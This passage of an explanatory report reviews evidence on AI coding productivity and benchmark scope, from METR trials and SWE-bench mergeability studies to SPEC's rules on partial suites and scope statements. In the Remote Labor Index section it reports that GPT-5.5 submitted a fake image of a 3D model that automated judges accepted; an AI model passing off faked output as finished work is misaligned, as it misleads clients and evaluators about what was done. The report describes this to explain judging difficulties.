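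METR thinks the true gain was larger, because the trial was missing many of the tasks that AI helps with most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers refused to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged some too. As AI improved, the trial included fewer of the tasks that AI helped with most, which hid the improvement.

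*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. The adjustment raises the estimated overall speedup from 6% to 20%, but it uses assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. Developers who run an agent also often work on something else while they wait, so they can't easily say how long each task took, and this problem is hard to correct statistically.

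METR concludes that AI probably speeds up these developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

An AI could score well on a benchmark and still slow developers down if its code passes the tests but needs a lot of further work. In August 2025, METR checked for this on 18 tasks from two of the projects in its first trial. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the tests that the project's developers had written, and its code passed them 38% of the time.

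METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts and judged that none was fit to merge into the project as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had documentation that was missing or below the project's standard. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that had passed, about a third of the 1.3 hours a typical task took a person. The agent had therefore done much of the work, though it hadn't finished any of the tasks.

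A larger study followed in March 2026. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

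The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so some of their rejections reflect differences in taste. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with 34% of its patches accepted has an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points lower on average than the models' test scores. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

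Style was one reason for these rejections, but some patches broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. Clearer instructions might prevent many of the style problems, and METR doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. The study also covered only 95 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks and none from Django, which supplied the most. Newer models may do better, so the 24-point gap is best treated as a measurement of models from 2024 and 2025.

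### More code than finished software

After a developer writes code, it has to go through several more stages before anyone can use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effect of AI at each of these stages, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters in the same year might have been using AI privately.

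The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete a task on their own. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a proposal that a project accept changes, and a release is a numbered version for people to use.

| Measure of output | After adoption, relative to no AI |
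|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The same developers thus produced 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights is

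$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

Here A is the output that AI has increased, H is human effort, and Y is the result, with all three starting at 1. The elasticity σ describes how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Doubling A then raises Y to only 1.21, and even unlimited A raises it no higher than 1.26.

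When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law for a kernel that takes half the running time. Doubling A would then raise Y to 1.33, and Y would stay below 2 however large A became. The σ estimate of 0.25 therefore implies a tighter bottleneck than in a program where half the original running time stays fixed.

Counting releases may understate the gain, since each release can contain more than before. The data also leave out most software that companies build for their own use. And because the developers chose when to adopt the tools, some may have done so just before a busy period. Demirer and colleagues found no sign that adopters' output was growing faster before adoption, which makes a gradual trend less likely but doesn't rule out a sudden change.

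The researchers also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, though the increase was small on some marketplaces. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. It isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

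### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, a software company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the results using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests opened per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 by April 2026, a 2.09× increase.

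AI may not have caused all of the 2.09× increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers' output in the same month. Their main estimate is a 1.46× increase, most of it associated with how much the developer had used AI rather than with the initial switch. The rest came from a rise across the whole company. Better models and automated code review could have contributed to that rise, so the researchers put the total effect of AI between about 1.5× and 2.09×.

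Even the lower figure is uncertain. Productive developers may use AI more because they have more work to do, which would exaggerate the association with use. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither was significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods underestimate an effect that grows with use.

Pull requests were also the company's official target, so developers had a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, but they don't seem to have done so. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance.

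The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change didn't rise, which is some evidence that quality held up, but people were also checking less of the code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

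Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (separate collections of code) created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. The difference between the two effects was significant. This comparison helps explain why the Copilot and METR trials had different results, because it comes from one company with the same AI tools throughout. But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause.

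He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case because it was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending. They measured pull requests rather than what reached customers. In the data from Demirer and colleagues, releases rose much less than pull requests, so a company that doubles its pull requests may not have doubled its releases.

### Paid projects in other fields

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects, most of them outside software. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the company Scale AI built it from 240 projects by freelancers on the site Upwork. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client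 would accept it.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

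This is strong evidence that AI progress extends to open-ended work, because each project requires a complete product that a client could use. But some of the increase comes from changes to the test setup rather than better models. The July tests added a second agent that criticised the first one's work and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. US export controls interrupted its test after 218 projects, but counting the other 22 as failures would lower its score only to 14.6%.

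Like the broad coding gains of large models, the rise doesn't prove transfer, because developers may have trained the models on design and animation too.

The July tests also help explain why benchmarks tend to use work that a computer can check. Automated judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's by about 2.5 times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model itself. Human judges are more reliable but cost more, so a test like this is harder to repeat for every new AI model.

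Succeeding at a single project is also different from doing a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a November test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the organisation's standard for its employees.

### Which kinds of work do agent benchmarks cover?

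Tests like the Remote Labor Index are still unusual. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), by Zora Wang and colleagues, compares 43 agent benchmarks with a US government database of occupations and their work activities. The researchers used a language model to match sample tasks from each benchmark to these activities. For instance, a request to write a sorting program matches the activity of writing and maintaining computer programs.

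*Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study, gives the number of matching examples for three groups of occupations. The last column of the table shows this number divided by the size of the workforce.

| Occupations | Benchmark examples | US workers | Examples per million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 8,622 | 5.2 million | 1,658 |
| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 18.2 million | 175 |
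| Management | 676 | 11 million | 61 |

Computing and mathematics have about 27 times as many benchmark examples per worker as management. All 43 benchmarks together covered 56.5% of the computer-based work activities in the study, and the broadest one, GDPval, covered 47.8% by itself.

These numbers show which kinds of work the tests cover, not how well models do that work. A benchmark could have hundreds of examples of one activity and still test it badly. Some of the matches may also be wrong, because a language model made them. Since the tests are concentrated in computing, an average across existing agent benchmarks would mostly reflect computing, and would barely show it if AI were improving much more slowly at management.

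### How much does AI speed up AI research?

AI companies try to measure how much AI speeds up their own research, partly because AI that helps build better AI could make progress much faster. One simple method is to ask staff, but their answers depend on what they are asked. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3× for speed and between 1.4× and 2× for value, depending on the wording.

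The speedup on the tasks people do with AI can differ from the increase in the value of their work, because people take on different tasks when AI makes some of them faster. Suppose a researcher spends seven hours of an eight-hour day on her usual analysis, at her usual speed. In the remaining hour, she uses AI to build a dashboard that would have taken her 17 hours by hand. She has done 24 hours' worth of work in eight, a speedup of 3×. But she would never have spent 17 hours on a dashboard. If it is worth as much to her team as two hours of analysis, the value of her day has risen from eight hours of analysis to nine, or by 12.5%.

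The survey shows what people believe, and its sample wasn't random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their speed. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work.

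A second method examines the work itself, so it doesn't rely on engineers' memories. Epoch AI analysed changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long each change would take an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, engineers produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of their days. But this method still measures time saved, so the dashboard would count as 17 hours.

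Neither method shows how fast the AI models themselves are improving. METR estimated this for Anthropic in November 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, it found that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It concluded that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the acceleration.

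The measured doubling applies only to well-specified tasks, so research that requires choosing a good question may have sped up less. How much of the doubling can be attributed to AI depends on how much other changes, such as additional computing power, contributed. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

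By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed an unusually high score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment.

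AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much if experiments, computing power or human decisions are the bottleneck. For example, AlphaEvolve's improvement to a training kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. But progress might have slowed without AI, so a steady rise doesn't prove that AI made no difference. In an interview published in late November by The News International, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. His claim seems hard to reconcile with the October report, unless the effect is very recent or has only kept progress from slowing.

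OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether a single number can track this kind of progress. OpenAI's suggested measure is *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each of the N words or word fragments that actually come next, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. A lower perplexity is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the *loss* that developers try to reduce in pretraining, the first and most general stage of a model's training.

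In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published its record of how well its models predicted the company's own code after pretraining. METR calculated from these data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI then proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested perplexity as a possible measure. Perplexity has the advantage of working for models built several years apart, whereas tests like HumanEval soon become too easy.

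Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limits based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable after pretraining.

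A model can improve in an important way while its perplexity barely changes. Suppose a 1,000-word solution depends on one difficult word, and a new model raises the probability of that word from 1% to 50% while predicting the rest as before. The new model is far more likely to solve the problem, but its perplexity on the text is only about 0.4% lower. OpenAI's published record also covers only one kind of text, its own code. The sevenfold acceleration is good evidence that its models are getting better at predicting that code much faster than before, but measuring how much faster their abilities are growing would require testing finished models on other work.

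## What do existing rules say about partial benchmarks, and are they followed?

Most published rules allow researchers to run part of a benchmark suite if they explain what they left out, but many researchers give no explanation. In a 2003 survey of computer architecture papers, four-fifths of those that used SPEC's integer programs ran only some of them, mostly without giving a reason. Security papers from 2015 had the same problem. SPEC's own rules bind anyone who publishes official scores from its suites. Nearly all the other rules are only advice, including the guidance on AI benchmarks that government bodies issued in 2026.

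### Missing programs in processor research

Researchers who design processors usually test their ideas in simulation, which is slow, so they have a reason to run as few programs as possible. In *MisSPECulation* (2003), Daniel Citron of IBM surveyed 173 papers from three leading conferences to see how many ran SPEC's full integer suite. The 2000 edition had 12 programs, including a C compiler, a chess program and a file compressor. Of the 115 papers that used SPEC's integer programs, only 23 ran the whole suite. At one conference in 2002, 16 papers used the suite and 4 ran all of it. Only 3 of the other 12 explained why they left programs out.

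Hennessy, Citron and colleagues debated the survey at a conference panel (*The Use and Abuse of SPEC*, 2003), and Citron added the newest papers to it for the occasion. The 105 papers that used the 2000 integer suite used an average of eight of its programs. About 30 papers that used only part of a suite gave some explanation, and more than 80 gave none. The most common explanation was that the missing programs weren't relevant to the problem. Convenience probably mattered too, because the nine most popular programs were the nine with smaller inputs available for simulation.

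Citron also estimated how much the omissions could matter. He supplied values for the missing programs in several published papers and recalculated the averages. One speedup fell from 1.42× to 1.16×. The reasoning is Amdahl's law applied to a suite, since programs that gain nothing dilute the gains of the others. For example, if a technique makes five programs 1.42 times as fast and has no effect on the other seven, its geometric mean over all 12 is

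$$(1.42^5 \times 1^7)^{1/12} \approx 1.16$$

Citron's lower figure is an estimate that depends on the values he assumed for programs nobody had run. The averages hardly changed when he assumed the missing programs would gain about as much as the others, and they fell most when he assumed no gain. He also found that papers that used fewer programs reported higher speedups. Some researchers may have dropped disappointing results, but a paper about one kind of code would also tend to use fewer programs and have larger gains on them.

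The survey worried David Patterson, co-author of two widely used textbooks on computer design. He told the panel that researchers shouldn't pick and choose from SPEC's suite. People had spent years choosing the programs as a set, and a company that reported only some of them would upset everybody. Patterson had looked for a technical reason for leaving programs out, such as a programming language that researchers couldn't compile, but found none. Some researchers had told him that "the results don't look too good if I include all the results". He thought the pressure to publish might be to blame, since the conference had rejected about 80% of the papers it received.

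Gurindar Sohi defended partial suites. He argued that companies had developed SPEC to compare machines and that no single idea in processor design helps every program equally. In his view, a study of branch prediction, in which a processor guesses the outcome of a decision before it is known, doesn't need floating-point programs. Similarly, he said, a company doesn't have to test a new cholesterol drug on every other illness.

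Sohi also doubted that a complete suite makes a study sound. Many researchers used the precompiled programs that came with a simulator from his own group, and 20% of the instructions in those programs did nothing. He preferred a paper with three programs and more insight to one with the complete suite and less. He believed that about 95% of researchers were honest, and he gave harmless reasons for missing results, such as an experimental compiler that can't yet handle every program.

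John Hennessy, the moderator, replied to the drug comparison by joking that Viagra began as a heart drug and turned out to work much better for something else. Tests outside the target class can reveal unexpected gains as well as failures. Asanović found such gains when he tried vector execution on integer programs.

Sohi's argument is a good reason to leave out irrelevant programs, much as Zheng and colleagues had a good reason to test VecTrans on hard loops. But it doesn't justify leaving programs out without explanation, as at least 80 papers did.

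### Tuning for a single program

Even a full run of a suite can give an unfair average, because a large gain on one program can raise it. SPEC's 1989 suite included matrix300, a program of matrix calculations that SPEC had chosen to test a computer's memory system. A textbook page in *SPEC Benchmarks*, a set of teaching notes, says that an improved compiler reorganised those calculations into blocks. Almost all the data the processor needed was then in the cache, so the program no longer tested the rest of the memory system. SPEC dropped it from the 1992 edition.

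The suite had ten programs. Making one of them five times as fast would raise the geometric mean by 17% if the other nine didn't change. Dividing matrices into blocks is a legitimate technique that also helps other matrix code, so the gain was real for that kind of program. A buyer who ran other kinds would have benefited little.

SPEC's rules now require optimisations to apply beyond its own benchmarks. The rules for the 2017 edition treat each published result as a claim that the optimisations behind it "improve performance for a class of programs larger than the SPEC CPU 2017 suites" (SPEC, 2020). The optimisations must also produce correct code for a larger class of programs, and the vendor must recommend them for such a class.

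SPEC applied this rule to Intel in February 2024. It found that some versions of Intel's compiler included an optimisation with "narrow applicability", according to the notice reprinted in ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024). The optimisation relied on prior knowledge of the code and data in one benchmark, xalancbmk, which processes XML documents. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that SPEC added the notice to more than 2,600 results, mostly from 2022. SPEC stopped publishing results that use the optimisation but left the old ones in its database for reference.

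ServeTheHome expected a fairly small effect on overall scores because xalancbmk is only one of ten programs in each integer suite. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate of up to 9%. To raise the geometric mean of ten programs by 9%, a single program would have to run about 2.4 times as fast, since 1.09 to the tenth power is about 2.37. A buyer who saw only the overall score could not have known that one program had sped up that much.

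For the 2026 edition, SPEC dropped its requirement that a method improve performance for a larger class of programs and instead banned "benchmark specials", methods so narrowly tuned to a SPEC program that they wouldn't reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code. A method is a benchmark special if, for instance, it recognises a benchmark by name or depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark. A method normally passes if it speeds up at least one piece of independent real-world code by more than 1.75%, based on the median of ten runs with the method and ten without. If these tests conflict or neither is conclusive, SPEC's committee weighs other evidence, such as whether the method works on very different pieces of code.

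This is a test of transfer, but it is easy to pass. A method that doubles the speed of a SPEC program could pass by making one other program 2% faster. The blocking that spoiled matrix300 would probably also pass. The ban should therefore exclude tricks that work only on the benchmark, but a compliant score can still overstate the gain on other programs.

Another rule limits tuning for individual programs. The improved compiler in the matrix300 case used special settings for that program and one other. SPEC now requires a "base" score, measured with the same optimisation settings for every program in a suite. Testers can add a "peak" score with separate settings for each program.

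### Whom SPEC's rules bind

SPEC's rules are part of its licence, so anyone who publishes a result must follow them or label the result as an estimate. Any SPEC member can ask for the raw files behind a public claim, and the tester must supply them within ten working days. SPEC doesn't use independent auditors, but it says its processor committee includes AMD, Arm, Dell, Intel and Nvidia, so rival companies have a motive to check one another's claims.

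Researchers have more freedom, since they may be working with a prototype or an unfinished compiler. SPEC encourages them to follow as many rules as practical. If they can't follow a rule, they must disclose this and mark any official SPEC metric as estimated. SPEC considers this especially important for major departures, such as a test in which only some of the programs give correct results.

Under a separate fair-use rule, SPEC allows researchers to compare their own numbers with official results only if readers can tell the two apart. The rule also forbids presenting a subset's average as a SPEC score. In an example reprinted in Oracle's *Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) CPU 2017 benchmark results License*, a society that combines part of a graphics benchmark into its own score may call that score "GamePerfMark" but not "SPECgame".

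### Checklists for authors and reviewers

Where no licence sets the rules, the quality of benchmarking depends on the people who write and review papers. SIGPLAN, an association of programming-language researchers, set up a committee in 2017 to help them. Its chair was Steve Blackburn, whose 2016 paper with Diwan and others had warned about claims that go beyond the evaluation behind them. The committee sampled recent papers from five leading conferences and, as SIGPLAN's *Empirical Evaluation Guidelines* explains, turned the common faults into a one-page checklist. Several items in the October 2018 version from SIGPLAN apply directly to narrow benchmarks:

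- Authors should limit their claims to what the evidence supports. "Works for all Java" is too broad if they tested only a subset of the Java language.
- They should use an established suite where a suitable one exists. If they use a partial or home-made suite instead, they should explain why and describe the possible limitations.
- Under "Kernels instead of full applications", authors who claim that a system benefits applications should test it on applications, because kernels may lack important features of complete programs.
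- A summary should reflect the full range of results. Speedups of 4%, 6%, 7% and 49% shouldn't become "up to 49%". By this standard, the range that Taneja and colleagues reported for GPT-4 should have included the loops that became slower.

Some people objected that preferring standard suites would encourage researchers to tune their work for those suites. SIGPLAN replied that it more often saw researchers in its field run only part of a suite or pick favourable programs. The objection is stronger for language models, because some developers have trained models specifically for SWE-bench.

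The checklist is advisory. SIGPLAN had no plans to make it part of conference reviews and accepted that a paper could fall short on an item or two and still deserve publication.

In *Systems Benchmarking Crimes*, Heiser sets a stricter standard for research on operating systems and similar software. He accepts that some SPEC programs won't run on an experimental system, for example because they need too much memory, but he wants a convincing explanation for each missing program. He rejects any overall average computed from a subset, because the missing programs could reverse the trend. He also expects researchers to check for slowdowns outside the area they are trying to improve.

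Heiser doesn't accept that any subset of SPEC is "representative" either. Other researchers have used statistical clustering to find SPEC programs that behave alike on existing processors. Choosing a subset this way is better than choosing one for convenience, but programs that behave alike now could still respond differently to a new optimisation. Heiser's rules aren't official, though he warns authors that breaking one brings a paper he reviews close to rejection.

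### Partial suites in security papers

To find out how common such faults are, van der Kouwe, Heiser and colleagues adapted Heiser's list into 22 flaws for *SoK* and looked for them in 50 papers from four leading security conferences. The papers describe defences against attacks. Most of these defences slow programs down, so the papers include benchmarks to show that the slowdown is small. Two people classified each paper independently and then resolved their disagreements.

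The question of partial suites applied to 42 of the 50 papers. Of these, 4 of the 9 from 2010 and 24 of the 33 from 2015 ran only part of a suite without proper justification. Together with one paper that was too vague to judge, they make up 69% of the 42. Only one of the 50 papers had none of the 22 flaws.

The share of papers with unjustified subsets appears to rise from 44% to 73%, but nine papers from 2010 are too few to establish a trend. Practice showed no sign of improvement in the five years after Heiser first published his list. SIGPLAN's checklist came later, so these counts can't show whether it helped.

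Van der Kouwe and colleagues looked at which programs were often missing and think the omissions probably made the slowdown from the defences look smaller than it was. For example, a defence that adds work to memory operations will look faster if the tests leave out perlbench, a SPEC program that uses memory heavily. They found no evidence of deliberate cheating, and they admit that some of their own past papers have flaws. They argue that many of the problems with partial suites would disappear if authors said they had used a subset and explained why they chose it.

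### How researchers build language-model benchmarks

The surveys of processor and security papers looked at researchers who ran only part of a suite. A language-model benchmark can be narrow even when researchers run all of it, because its makers chose which tasks to include. Bean and colleagues studied those choices in 445 benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and filtered them with keywords and a language model. A team of 29 experts then made the final selection and reviewed each paper.

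The table shows four ways to choose tasks, each with an invented example for a bug-fixing benchmark. The last column gives the share of the reviewed benchmarks that used only that method.

| Method | Example | Used only this method |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Reuse bug reports that someone has already collected | 12.3% |
| Targeted | Decide which kinds of bug matter, then look for examples of each | 17.5% |
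| Criterion | Keep bug reports that meet a rule, such as having a test for the fix | 10.8% |
| Random | Define a large pool of bug reports and draw from it by chance | 7.0% |

Many benchmarks combined sampling methods. Overall, 55.2% used at least some targeted sampling and 46.2% used at least some criterion sampling, both far more than used random sampling. Targeted sampling can be a good way to include rare kinds of task, but the usual formulas for a margin of error assume random sampling. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

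Just over half of the papers (53.4%) presented evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability. Some of this evidence was weak, such as the makers' own suggestion that their design better captured what users wanted. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Reused tasks can bring hidden limits, and 42.6% of the benchmarks took data from earlier ones. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a maths exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so they don't test how well a model handles larger numbers. TSVC's fixed array sizes create a similar problem.

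Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist. The first is to define the ability being measured and state which parts the benchmark covers and which it excludes. Others include choosing tasks that represent the whole range, analysing models' errors, and justifying the link between the tasks and the ability. Not every benchmark can meet every item, so they suggest publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each item skipped.

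The percentages are approximate because the reviewers had to interpret the papers. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, so it gives a good picture of academic practice up to then, but not of the company-built benchmarks used in many recent model launches.

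### Official guidance on AI benchmarks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two documents on AI benchmarks in early 2026. The first was a draft set of voluntary practices for running benchmarks and reporting the results. NIST invited comments on the draft until the end of March (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, 2026).

The second document is about statistics and covers generalising from a score in more depth. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of it, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* (performance on the questions in the benchmark) from *generalized accuracy* (performance on the larger set of similar questions). Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 80 of a benchmark's 100 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. If the 100 questions are a random sample of similar ones, a textbook 95% interval for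 its generalized accuracy runs from about 72% to 88%. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark without clear evidence that they differ on the larger set.

Generalized accuracy still covers only questions like the tested ones, so it doesn't help with extrapolating to a different task class.

*Best Practice* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, deals more directly with coverage. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Its guidance advises outside evaluators to define what they are measuring and to "acknowledge any excluded aspects", a phrase that also appears in the checklist from Bean and colleagues. It also advises them to consider how well a benchmark covers the relevant tasks and to inspect the questions where possible. The network warns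 that automatic marking can push people towards measuring whatever a computer can easily score.

But the network's document doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it refers evaluators to other sources on the problems of testing agents. Both omissions matter for benchmarks like SWE-bench, because developers usually test models on them as agents and readers often treat the score as a measure of coding in general.

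The European Union has the strongest official wording. As the network notes, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The requirement is in the code's safety and security chapter, which concerns severe risks such as large-scale cyberattacks, so it wouldn't normally apply to a coding score in a product announcement.

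## Why should a report name the tasks it did not test, and how?

Readers often apply a benchmark result to tasks that nobody ran, and the people who ran the benchmark are in the best position to warn them. They can do so with a *scope statement*, a sentence or table that lists the task classes a result covers and those it doesn't. The case for including one has five steps:

1. A method's effect differs between task classes.
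2. A single average hides those differences.
3. Authors know how they chose their tasks better than readers do.
4. Readers act on the wider claim.
5. Authors should therefore state the limits.

### Evidence and judgement

There is good evidence that effects differ between task classes. Peng and colleagues tested SysLLMatic, which profiles a program and rewrites its slowest parts, with and without the component that uses its catalogue of optimisation patterns. Adding this component cut the average latency gain from 6.25× to 1.55× on the small scientific kernels of SciMark2, but raised it from 1.05× to 1.54× on the five DaCapo applications. Testing on only one of these suites would have given a misleading picture of the catalogue's value.

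An average can hide such differences. The 1.54× comes almost entirely from BioJava, since none of the other four applications improved its latency by as much as 10%. Blackburn and colleagues describe a similar problem with response times in part of Gmail. The times formed two clusters, one for a fast path through the system and one for a slow path, so the mean and standard deviation were misleading.

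Authors usually know things about their tasks that readers can't find out. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, give an example from Lindsay's research. In a 2004 study, many undergraduates came to "remember" putting slime in a teacher's desk as children, although the researchers had made the event up. One researcher interviewed all the students, and Lindsay thought she was skilled at making the suggestions convincing. That may have increased the number of false memories, but the original article didn't discuss it. Authors don't know everything, though, and few compiler researchers suspected that environment variables could change a measured speedup until somebody tested it.

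There is less evidence about readers. The 55.8% time saving from the Copilot trial spread much further than the warnings that came with it, and a company cited a single SWE-bench score as evidence that Chinese models were winning. These cases show that people repeat the wider claim, but not how often they choose a tool or model because of it.

Authors can describe how they selected their tasks in a few minutes, while a reader might need days to reconstruct it. Who should do this work is still a judgement, and someone could accept all of the evidence and think that readers should check for themselves. That may be reasonable to expect of an expert reviewer, but it is a lot to ask of a manager who is choosing a coding tool.

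### How a claim outruns its evaluation

Blackburn and colleagues describe an error that is especially relevant to narrow benchmarks, the "sin of inappropriateness," in which a claim goes beyond the scope of its evaluation. An example is a claim about energy use based on a study that measured only running time. Faster programs often use less energy, but the relationship depends on what the program is doing.

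A paper commits the "sin of inscrutability" when its wording misleads readers, even if the evaluation is sound. One example involves a garbage collector, the part of a language's runtime system that frees memory a program no longer needs. The paper gives the impression that total running time improved by 10%, when the collector improved by 10% and total time by 1%. The writers may have meant the correct claim, but readers come away with one ten times too large.

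A scope statement can correct misleading wording but can't supply missing measurements. If the evidence covers only some tasks, the claim has to be limited to those tasks.

Blackburn and colleagues assume that researchers are honest, and argue that even careful ones make these mistakes because the limits are hard to see. For many years, researchers tested garbage collectors with a single heap size (the amount of memory available to the program). They wrote as if the results applied to every size, although the best collector at one size may do badly at another. After several publications pointed this out, researchers normally tested a range of sizes.

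This is encouraging evidence that naming a limit can change how a field works. But it is the researchers' own account, not a count of papers. The improvement also came from wider testing, so it doesn't show that just stating that a test was narrow would have had the same effect.

### Constraints on generality in psychology

Simons and colleagues propose that every psychology paper reporting new research include a "constraints on generality" statement in its discussion section. The statement would identify the populations of people, materials and procedures for which the authors expect the finding to hold, and explain why. Authors should also consider whether a result depends on the time or culture in which they obtained it.

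A methods section describes what was tested, not how far the authors expect the result to apply. It might report that the participants were psychology students at the University of Illinois without saying whether the authors expect the same result from students elsewhere or from all adults. Similarly, readers can't tell from a list of 50 loops whether the authors expect the same speedup on other array loops.

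The researchers wrote sample statements for three of their own studies. One study found that bridge players were too optimistic about how they would do in each session, even though they accurately remembered their past results. In the statement for that study, the researchers predict a similar pattern in other games of skill in which people regularly face the same opponents, but add that it may hold only for games that also involve luck. They base the prediction partly on earlier studies of many other tasks and unpublished results from chess players. The possible limit comes from their reasoning about why bridge players might stay optimistic.

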